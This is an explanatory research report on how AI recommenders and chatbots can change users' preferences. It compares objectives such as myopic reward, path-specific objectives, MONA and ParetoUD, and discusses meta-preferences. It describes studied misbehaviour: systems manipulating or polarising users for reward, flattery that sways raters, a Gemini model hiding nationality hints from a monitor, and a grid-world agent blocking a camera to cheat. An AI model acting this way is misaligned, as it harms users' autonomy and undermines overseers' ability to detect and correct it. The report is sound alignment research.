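They differ on the headline. The myopic system shows it because Tuesday's loss doesn't count. The score of 1.10 for the original user assumes that this user is there to see both posts. Everitt and colleagues' diagram has no node for users leaving, so a designer could instead count the second prediction only if the user returns. The headline would then score 0.85, below gardening.

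The path-specific system chooses gardening because the designer classed the user's return as robust, so a lost visit still lowers the score. If the designer had classed the user's trust as delicate, the system would have calculated Tuesday's reward as though the headline had not reduced trust. The headline would then have scored 1.10 and won, because removing a system's incentive to influence something also removes its incentive to protect it.

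### Clickbait and longer horizons

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues used clickbait to argue that myopia isn't a general remedy. In their example, clickbait brings more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. The best policy shows clickbait when the horizon is one step, but not when it is longer. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

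According to Carroll and colleagues, lengthening the horizon affects a system's influence in three ways. The system can discover kinds of influence that take many steps, which a myopic system can't try during training. Slow influence also has more time to make up for early losses. In the invented example, starting with politics loses 0.2 clicks on Monday and gains 0.4 on Tuesday, so it raises the total only if Tuesday's clicks are included. But a longer horizon also includes the later losses that influence causes, and these can outweigh what clickbait gains at first. No single horizon guards against every kind of influence, and Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, a long enough horizon creates an incentive to change people.

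Whether myopia removes the incentive also depends on what counts as a step. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the system chooses a series of posts in a single decision, the user's opinions change as they read, and the clicks depend on the changed opinions. The system therefore has an incentive to change opinions even though it looks only one step ahead. To remove that incentive, the step must be short enough for the reward to arrive before the preferences change. A single long chatbot reply might already be too long a step.

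### Change without an incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. Population-based training compared recommenders by how well they would have done if users' interests had followed the default path. Across 100 runs, interests changed less than under the usual comparison, while loyalty changed as much and accuracy was about the same. Training took less than 15% longer. Using a random recommender to simulate the default path worked slightly better than two simpler methods.

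Interests still drifted through the usual feedback loop, and even a random recommender caused some drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed correctly in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it.

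They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions and can think critically about them. They admit that proving stability is an open problem. The 2023 experiment on X, in which the algorithmic feed shifted some users' political views, is modest evidence against complete stability. The experiment can't show whether the shift came from an incentive to change users' views or was accidental.

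Removing the incentive also does not prevent the polarisation that reallyeli described in the forum discussion, in which a system shows radicalising content only to get an immediate click. A penalty could help because it is based on the preference change itself.

The earlier simulations suggest that removing the incentive would be enough only where the incentive is what causes the preference change. The system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would have had no reason to polarise users, because polarising them was worthwhile only for the later clicks. Removing the incentive would have changed little in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where recommenders that selected only for present interest still narrowed users' tastes.

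### What the designer has to know

To remove an incentive, a designer has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices about the system and its objective. This is true of the arrows into the reward, but the arrows between a person's beliefs, moods, habits and preferences are much harder to establish.

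The path-specific objective also requires a counterfactual that no experiment can measure beyond a single step. Measuring it directly would require the same user both to see a post, so that it could affect their loyalty, and not to see it, so that their preferences followed the default path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use simulation instead. They call Carroll and colleagues' work on modelling users' preferences promising, but counterfactual preferences were among the hardest things to estimate in that work.

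Their best reply is that errors in this estimate don't restore the incentive. If the software gets the default preferences wrong, the system will serve tastes the user wouldn't have had, but it still can't gain by creating new ones. A penalised system, by contrast, can gain by changing users in ways the model underestimates.

This protection covers only what the designer has classed as delicate. A system that is free to build loyalty could make users compulsive, because a user who checks an app compulsively looks loyal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. Ashton and Franklin go further and argue that causal analysis alone can't identify manipulation.

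### Short horizons for language models

Carroll and colleagues say that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles a myopic objective. It can reward replies that work like clickbait, which people rate highly at first and regret later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes rate conversations favourably even when these could disempower them, for instance by weakening their judgement. The researchers also tested preference models, which score replies and serve as the reward in training. They generated several replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and selected the replies that a preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes favoured a disempowering reply when a better one was available. The researchers suggest that ratings may mainly capture immediate satisfaction, and propose rewarding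 empowerment explicitly.

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward is the immediate reward plus an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model. An overseer who expects clickbait to damage trust could give it a low score, and later clicks still wouldn't reward the system for changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case in which the immediate reward is absent.

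In one test, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor didn't notice. When the researchers used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward, the hints didn't appear. They returned when the approval score came from simulating the later decision and checking how it turned out. The overseer must therefore judge whether an action looks sensible without using its results.

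This test involved cheating on a task, and nobody's preferences changed. But the incentive to change preferences has the same form, because an early action earns reward only through its effect on a later step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent faults within one step, such as a flattering reply, and that it leaves an incentive to sway the overseer. The second limitation is especially serious for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings, since the overseer is then the person whose preferences need protection. MONA can also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

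A designer would usually have to train a model to act as the overseer. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the published results Heath used for comparison, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat yet, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

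## Deciding whose evaluation counts when preferences change

A recommender trained on clicks serves the preferences a person has at each moment. Penalising preference shifts, or rewarding the original user's predicted clicks, also serves preferences the person may no longer have. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues compare such choices directly and ask which of a person's changing evaluations an AI system should serve.

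Their first example is Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. She then endorses the assistant's influence, though it might have horrified her original self.

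### A model with changing rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. The Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which cognitive state the person is in.

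A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including moods and beliefs. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing methods for learning rewards from people can't reliably separate a preference from a passing mood or a mistaken belief. The reward in their model can therefore change without a change in what the person likes.

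Let R(θ, t) be the value that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t, even if they are in a different state at that step. Someone who isn't a conspiracy theorist can then have a view on what the system should show them if they became one. The value of a policy π over H steps, judged throughout from a single cognitive state, is

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R(θ, t)]

A cognitive state is reachable if some policy has a chance of producing it. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy maximises EU_θ for every reachable θ. In that case, a designer can't say which policy is best without deciding whose evaluation counts.

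Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid the decision by treating the person's cognitive state as another fact about the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it, because this either scores each step by the person's state at the time, which is already a choice, or leaves the question open. They also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent the problem once the designer has chosen how to score whole histories, so the difficulty lies in choosing the score.

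They define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states that the person may go through:

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This is broader than Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting at random. Changing people doesn't increase the reward, but if random actions change them anyway, the objective has an influence incentive. Rewarding the original user's predicted clicks can therefore remove the control incentive while leaving an influence incentive in place.

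### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The table gives the value of each action at each step.

| Judged by | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

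The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best by both evaluations, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, as a recommender trained on clicks roughly does. This is the real-time reward objective, Σ R(θ_t, t). Its appeal is that the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at the first step, while Bob is still himself, and earns 100 at each later one. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting Bob wins by 100 to 30, and the gap then grows by 90 with every step. (An appendix table classes the conversion as best at every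 horizon, which these numbers contradict.)

A defender of the objective could say that if the converted Bob really enjoys each step that much, converting him is good for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes 100 points mean the same to both Bobs and that a life's value is the sum of its moments, both of which philosophers dispute. The original Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting an objection that grows in proportion to the horizon, but the converted Bob could then report higher numbers too, and this escalation would never end.

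Real-time reward can even favour influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the change. In another example, the original person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person values them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but influencing the person until the last step and then stopping earns 185, because the changed person scores both options higher. Carroll and colleagues would respect the shared preference for inaction, though they concede that a reader might conclude the opposite. If the influence were a foul-tasting medicine that cured depression, the higher total would seem a good reason to give it.

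### When a long horizon guarantees an incentive

Bob's case suggests a general rule, which Carroll and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and exactly two cognitive states. The person starts in θ_0, moves to θ′ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation, and can never move back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s′ be the world state just after the influencing action. The theorem requires some policy π for which

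r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s_0, θ_0) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences the person. If this holds, real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof relies on influence causing only a one-time loss of reward. Reaching and taking the influencing action may lose a lot, but the loss is finite, and afterwards the system gains more than ε per step on average, so with enough steps it comes out ahead. In Bob's case the system loses 110 on the first step. The average rewards are 100 and 10, so it then gains 90 per step and is ahead by the third. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he recovers if the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same because the system never stops.

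The condition covers both harmful and beneficial influence. A tutor that gave a pupil a lasting love of mathematics would satisfy it. The theorem also requires a horizon of unspecified length, which could be longer than any a company would use in training, and it concerns the best policies, which training may not find. If people recovered from influence by themselves, the system might have to give up reward repeatedly to keep influencing them, and the guarantee would no longer follow from this proof.

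### Derek and the life of a poet

A designer worried by Bob's case might score every step by the person's initial cognitive state, Σ R(θ_0, t). Carroll and colleagues show that a system scored this way can still have an incentive to change the person, even though later evaluations don't count. Their example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In one example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. If he takes up poetry, he will come to hate the life and value each step of it at −10. By his initial evaluation, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him one, which changes the preferences the system is serving.

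Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at 10 and each step of his present life at 0, but that once he is an unhappy poet he values each step at −10. Ten steps as a poet then score 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by the preferences he has while living them. Even if he hated the life a hundred times as much, the system would still choose it for him, because the objective does not include his later evaluation. Optimising initial reward can therefore produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the real-time measure.

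The same objective can hold people's preferences in place, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under that objective keeps him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because the converted Bob would ask the system to keep doing what it was doing.

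They also analyse, but do not run, a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the person gets a small bonus for tasks they enjoy. Delivering an onion moves their taste halfway towards onions, and delivering a plate moves it halfway towards plates. Suppose someone who enjoys only plates picks up an onion to help the team's score. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block the way to the pot, to keep the person from acquiring a taste for onions. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates instead, because an onion-lover can earn three bonuses per soup and a plate-lover only one. But a finished soup is worth 25 points, so either obstruction would be worthwhile only if the team lost very little soup.

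### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the system would do under each one to Bob, if he starts in his original state and the horizon is long, and to Derek, if he starts out ambitious. Each sum is taken over all steps and stands for its expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
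| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given inaction) · R(θ, t) | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), among policies that don't influence the person | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t), one step at a time | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
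| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), for a chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | The best policies that no reachable evaluation ranks below inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward uses the person's evaluation at the end, on the grounds that people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But the system can change the preferences behind that evaluation. A system maximising final reward would convert Bob even in a single step, because the converted Bob gives the conspiracy theories 100 in hindsight, while the original Bob would have given inaction 10. With Derek, the best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently because he then becomes ambitious again and looks back on the poetry with approval.

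Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting evaluations change as they would have without the system. It doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so his natural evaluation is the same as his initial one. Using this objective also means giving up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from influencing the person's preferences, then maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment. This prevents the system from scoring better by changing the person who evaluates it. In most of the paper's examples, however, the system can satisfy the constraint only by doing nothing. The constraint would rule out a therapy chatbot that changed how a patient thinks, even if the patient had come for that purpose.

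Myopic reward stops the system from planning to change a person for later reward, but it can favour clickbait, and a designer may not know whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user will watch in the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system makes one choice at a time, but the company repeatedly retrains its predictions on sessions that the latest version produced. They argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy that maximises watch time over a long horizon.

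Under privileged reward, the designer chooses one cognitive state, θ*, as the correct one. The result is fine if the designer chooses well, but how to choose is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could infer a person's "true" reward function from biased and inconsistent feedback, or put a person in the ideal state of mind to report it. Even if θ* is well chosen, the person may not stay in that state. A designer who believed that the ambitious Derek was the real one would still make him miserable.

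### Matching the objectives to existing methods

Reinforcement learning recommenders come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from demonstrations, resembles initial reward if giving the demonstrations doesn't change what they want. The path-specific objective resembles natural shifts reward. Privileged reward covers both methods that correct people's feedback for known biases and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

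The penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 fits only loosely under natural shifts reward, where the new paper places it. The penalised objective also includes real-time and initial reward, and it uses random slates in place of inaction.

Training a chatbot on human ratings is myopic if a step is a whole reply. If a step is a single word or part of a word, the objective is final reward, because the rater judges the sequence after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this second view helps explain why such training can produce flattery, since a reply can earn a high rating by influencing the rater. Collecting a rating after every turn and maximising the total over a conversation would be something like real-time reward. Learning the user's wishes first and then training on long simulated conversations would be closer to initial reward.

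These matches depend on strong assumptions. The information available to the system must reveal the person's cognitive state, different people must change in the same way, and training must cover the states that users will be in. In practice, the raters are often not the users, so the system has an incentive to influence the raters. Carroll and colleagues say that without these assumptions the learned reward would be an arbitrary mixture of many people's states. They liken this mixture to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

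### Acting only when every evaluation agrees

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence on two conditions. The policy must be "unambiguously desirable" (UD), meaning that every reachable evaluation ranks it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass this test, meaning that no other such policy does at least as well by every evaluation and better by at least one. The first condition protects each version of the person from a system that is worse than no system. The second stops the system from doing nothing when it could do something that every version would welcome.

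This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor would welcome either career, Taylor as a cook prefers cooking, and Taylor as a teacher prefers teaching. No policy is best for all three versions of Taylor, but all three rank staying stuck last. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

The method never compares one evaluation's points with another's. In Bob's case, each step of showing him conspiracy theories is worth 200 points more than inaction to the converted Bob and 110 points less to the original Bob. A designer who added these up would show him the theories, but under ParetoUD the loss to the original Bob rules this out. The unhappy Derek's evaluation similarly rules out encouraging him to write. Inaction always passes the first condition, and in both cases it is the only policy that does.

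ParetoUD often permits nothing because Θ includes every state that any policy could produce, however objectionable the policy. Suppose a tutoring system could turn a pupil against education. Θ then includes the state in which the pupil hates education, and if the pupil in that state would rank tutoring below inaction, ParetoUD forbids the system from tutoring. A more persuasive system can produce more states of mind, so its policy must satisfy more evaluations. The rule may therefore be most restrictive for the systems that could help most. Counting only the states that a proposed policy would produce would remove many of these obstacles, but the policy would then determine which evaluations count.

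ParetoUD is related to a debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and suggested requiring that people approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues present unambiguous desirability as generalising his test to policies with many steps.

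Unanimity can also permit too much, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks the two units he originally wanted. The paper lists this as one of the best policies under ParetoUD, yet Charlie rates his situation at −1 before the change and −5 after it.

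Each of Charlie's possible evaluations includes a fixed penalty for the anxiety that goes with it. When the designer compares two policies by the same evaluation, that penalty cancels, so only the amount Charlie drinks affects the comparison. Every evaluation favours two units over one, and none counts the harm of becoming more anxious. Reward functions that evaluate the change of state itself might count that harm. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess, but it weakens their claim that the method guarantees no harm to any version of the person.

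### How much the examples establish

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers must then either accept systems that often do nothing or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. The analysis assumes complete knowledge of how a person's evaluations change, so perfect forecasting would not solve the problem.

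The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues claim only that failures exist, and they chose the rewards to be plausible survey answers, not to match measurements. Some of the verdicts are also disputable. For example, the paper treats leaving Derek alone as the right answer, but many people would encourage a friend to attempt a lifelong ambition even if he might regret it.

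The eight objectives also don't cover every possibility, and the paper doesn't prove that every objective must fail. Mixtures are an obvious omission. The 2022 penalty would protect Bob over a long horizon if initial and natural preferences together had at least 45% of the weight. It would not protect Derek with the invented values used above. If the three terms had equal weight, each step as an unhappy poet would score (−10 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 3.3, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Giving his present unhappiness more than half of the weight would reverse that result, but it would also bring the objective close to the point at which converting Bob scores better than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues briefly considered applying rules for combining different people's evaluations to one person's different states, and thought they were no better at preventing undesirable influence.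 Pettigrew has proposed a weighted average of a person's evaluations at different times, which leaves open how to choose the weights.

Later work has mostly extended the problem. *Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD reduces alignment to triviality, and that designers need further principles for evaluating preference change because influence is "neither bad nor avoidable". This criticism fits Bob's case well but not Taylor's, where ParetoUD allows useful action. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a population instead of one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, the shape of social networks and differences between people.

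*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which a fixed reward model causes misalignment as people's preferences shift, and warns that moral preferences collected in a single session may not be stable. If a person's answers vary from week to week for no lasting reason, a system that optimises their initial reward could lock in a preference they held only on the day of the survey.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) challenges the idea that preferences adequately represent what people value, and therefore the assumption that AI systems should aim to satisfy them. On this view, a designer who has to choose between the two Bobs should first ask what reasons each has for his preference. The reward functions in the Dynamic Reward MDP can encode almost any standard for making that choice, but the designer would have to find the standard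 outside the model.

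## The argument that manipulation cannot be identified without meta-preferences

A designer who needs a standard from outside the model could ask what the person wants their own preferences to be. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that "the only way" to separate welcome preference shifts from unwelcome or manipulative ones is to learn users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their preferences. The paper is short and contains no experiments. It builds on *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which called for a new field to study how AI systems change what people want.

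### Guilty pleasures and unloved mushrooms

A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin combine preferences and meta-preferences in a table, shown here, to which this report adds two invented examples (vegetables and cigarettes).

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure: enjoys vegetables and is glad of it | Righteous hatred: dislikes cigarettes and is glad of it |
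| **Dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure: enjoys a film but wishes they didn't | Guilty hatred: dislikes exercise but wishes they enjoyed it |

A recommender that learns from clicks can at best detect whether people like something, not whether they want to like it. Suppose a feed gets two people who disliked running videos to enjoy them, without changing their views on whether to like running. One had always wished to be a runner, and moves from guilty hatred to righteous pleasure. The other is recovering from compulsive exercise and was glad to have lost interest, so the videos become a guilty pleasure. Both now click more often, and the platform's records look the same. Ashton and Franklin also ask whether people who like something as a guilty pleasure like different things from people who simply like it, but they leave the question open.

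The table doesn't settle which changes a person would welcome. Someone may be slightly ashamed of enjoying reality television and still not want to lose the taste for it. Ashton and Franklin therefore use a separate term, conative preference, for a preference about what one's preferences will be in the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom cooking. (The word usually has a wider meaning. Franklin and colleagues use it for any mental state that aims to bring something about instead of describing the world, and they count wishes about future preferences as meta-preferences.)

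A system can go against a conative preference by causing a change the person doesn't want, or by preventing one they do want. Ashton and Franklin consider both bad, and warn that the second could trap people in preferences they would like to lose. A recommender heavily penalised for any departure from initial preferences might never show the mushroom-hater a recipe that could lead him to like mushrooms.

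People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. The mushroom-hater might be happy to acquire the taste by cooking with friends, but object if an app instilled it by flashing images too quickly for him to notice. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. They contrast subliminal influence with learning and deliberate work on one's own character, which people generally accept.

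### Frankfurt's addicts and George's markets

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) made the idea that people judge their own desires prominent in philosophy. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is the more specific wish that a particular desire be the one that produces action. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want to act on the craving. He therefore has the second-order desire without the volition.

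Frankfurt also compared an addict who hates his craving with one who is happy to have it. Scanlon explains that, in Frankfurt's terms, the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. A recommender can produce a similar coincidence. Suppose a platform promotes running videos because they are cheap, and a user who acquires the taste happens to welcome it. The platform would have caused the same change in someone who hated the idea. If Frankfurt is right about the addict, a system that respects its users has to make any change to them partly because they want it to, so it needs some information about what they want.

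Frankfurt (2005) later described the underlying ability more broadly. People can observe what they feel as if from a distance, approve or disapprove of it, and want to remain the sort of person they are or become different. This desire to stay the same or change is close to a conative preference.

The economist David George brought second-order preferences into the study of markets in *Preference Pollution: How Markets Create the Desires We Dislike* (2001). According to Carroll and colleagues, he uses these preferences to judge people's welfare when their preferences change. By this standard, an advertiser can harm a customer by giving them a craving they would rather not have, even if they buy the product willingly and enjoy it. A measure based only on satisfied first-order preferences would count the sale as a benefit.

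### The steps of the argument

Ashton and Franklin don't number their premises, but their argument has roughly this form:

1. The same shift in preferences, caused in the same way, can be welcome to one user and unwelcome to another.
2. Methods based on baselines or causal diagrams consider only the shift and how it came about.
3. These methods therefore treat the two users alike.
4. The users differ in their meta-preferences.
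5. A designer who wants to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome or manipulative ones must therefore learn users' meta-preferences.

An invented example illustrates the first three steps. Maya and Tom each value a chess video at 0.2, and would still do so after a year of random slates. A feed shows them both the same videos and raises the value to 0.8. Maya had been hoping to get into chess, while Tom had given it up because it was taking over his evenings. Under the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022, each chess video adds 0.6 to the measured departure for both users. A heavy penalty protects Tom but gets in Maya's way, and a light one lets Maya develop the interest but leaves Tom unprotected. The path-specific objective scores chess videos for both users as if their interest were still 0.2, so the system has no incentive to increase that interest in either of them, even though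 Maya wants it to grow.

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind the 2022 penalty promising but its execution lacking, because it relies on random slates. They conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". That conclusion still allows a designer to add meta-preferences to the existing methods. For example, under the path-specific objective, the designer could class an interest in chess as delicate for Tom but not for Maya. The designer could also add the changes Maya asks for to her list of safe shifts. The second premise is therefore true of the methods as published, but it isn't a reason to abandon them.

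### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues independently support the claim that existing methods lack a necessary fact. In an appendix, they tell a second story with the same mathematics as the one about Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised. The tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. The energised Diana values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

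The numbers and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two situations. If those judgements about Diana and Bob are correct, any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure will produce the wrong behaviour in at least one situation. Carroll and colleagues add that the judgement about Diana is disputable, since nudging her against her present wishes might be paternalistic.

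The result depends on the model leaving out whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could tell the designer to record this difference, but they reply that designers would find it very hard to elicit everything relevant, especially in the form of rewards. In simple cases a designer can choose a suitable objective by hand, but a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and no one can check each kind of influence in advance.

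Ashton and Franklin's account suggests recording which desires and beliefs people wish they had. Even while she is tired, Diana may wish she felt like exercising, whereas the original Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions don't directly score the change from one state of mind to another. They list this as a limitation and suggest allowing reward functions to score such changes directly.

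Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tired Diana values becoming energised at 150. Her total for one nudge is then −100 + 150 = 50, which is better than the 10 she gets from being left alone. If Bob values his conversion at −50, his total falls to −150. The totals now differ, so the system can treat the two cases differently. But if Diana's wish were worth only 50, a nudge would score −50 and the trainer should leave her alone. Franklin and colleagues similarly caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The designer therefore has to measure a meta-preference's strength as well as its direction.

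An equally plausible explanation of the two stories is that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Someone who objects to Bob's conversion for that reason would still object if Bob had always wanted to be a conspiracy theorist. The attitudes in the model don't help to decide between the explanations, because Bob and Diana both reject the influence beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The example therefore shows that the model is missing a fact, but doesn't show that this fact is a meta-preference.

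### Unwelcome influence and manipulation

For welcome shifts, Ashton and Franklin's claim is nearly true by definition. If a shift is welcome when the person wants it, a designer has to find out whether the person wants it. The evidence may be indirect. For example, if Maya searches for beginners' chess lessons, a system could reasonably infer that she would like to become interested in chess.

Manipulation is different, because influence can be unwelcome without being manipulative. A man watches an accurate documentary about slaughterhouses, can no longer enjoy meat, and wishes he had never seen it. The film gave him a preference he doesn't want, but few people would say it manipulated him. Manipulative influence can also be welcome. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts promising children rewards for eating vegetables as manipulation, and notes that some manipulation has beneficial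 aims. A child who grows up to love vegetables may be glad it worked.

Preference-change preferences bring the account closer to identifying manipulation, because they concern how a person's preferences are changed. The man who watched the documentary may accept that facts can change him, even though he regrets this result. But a person who never wants to hear an opposing view has a preference-change preference against honest argument, and a friend who argues with him fairly isn't manipulating him. A cult member may approve of all the techniques the cult uses on her, yet most people would still call them manipulative.

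Ashton and Franklin write of "unwelcome or even manipulative" shifts, which suggests that they distinguish the two. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without permission and in a way that reduces their autonomy. Meta-preferences are relevant to permission but not to whether the change was deliberate. Knowing what users want also doesn't settle whether manipulation must be covert or harmful. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than "the only way". A method that ignores meta-preferences will misjudge some shifts, but one that uses them may still need other information to identify manipulation.

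### Systems that change the meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around their proposal by first changing a user's meta-preferences, so that the later change in preferences would appear legitimate. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

In one version of Carroll and colleagues' story, the assistant soothes Alice's worries about unhealthy eating. She may like fast food as much at the end as at the start, but she no longer minds liking it, which moves her from the guilty row of the table to the righteous one. A penalty on changes in how much she values each food would then be zero, and a check of her current meta-preferences would show that she approves.

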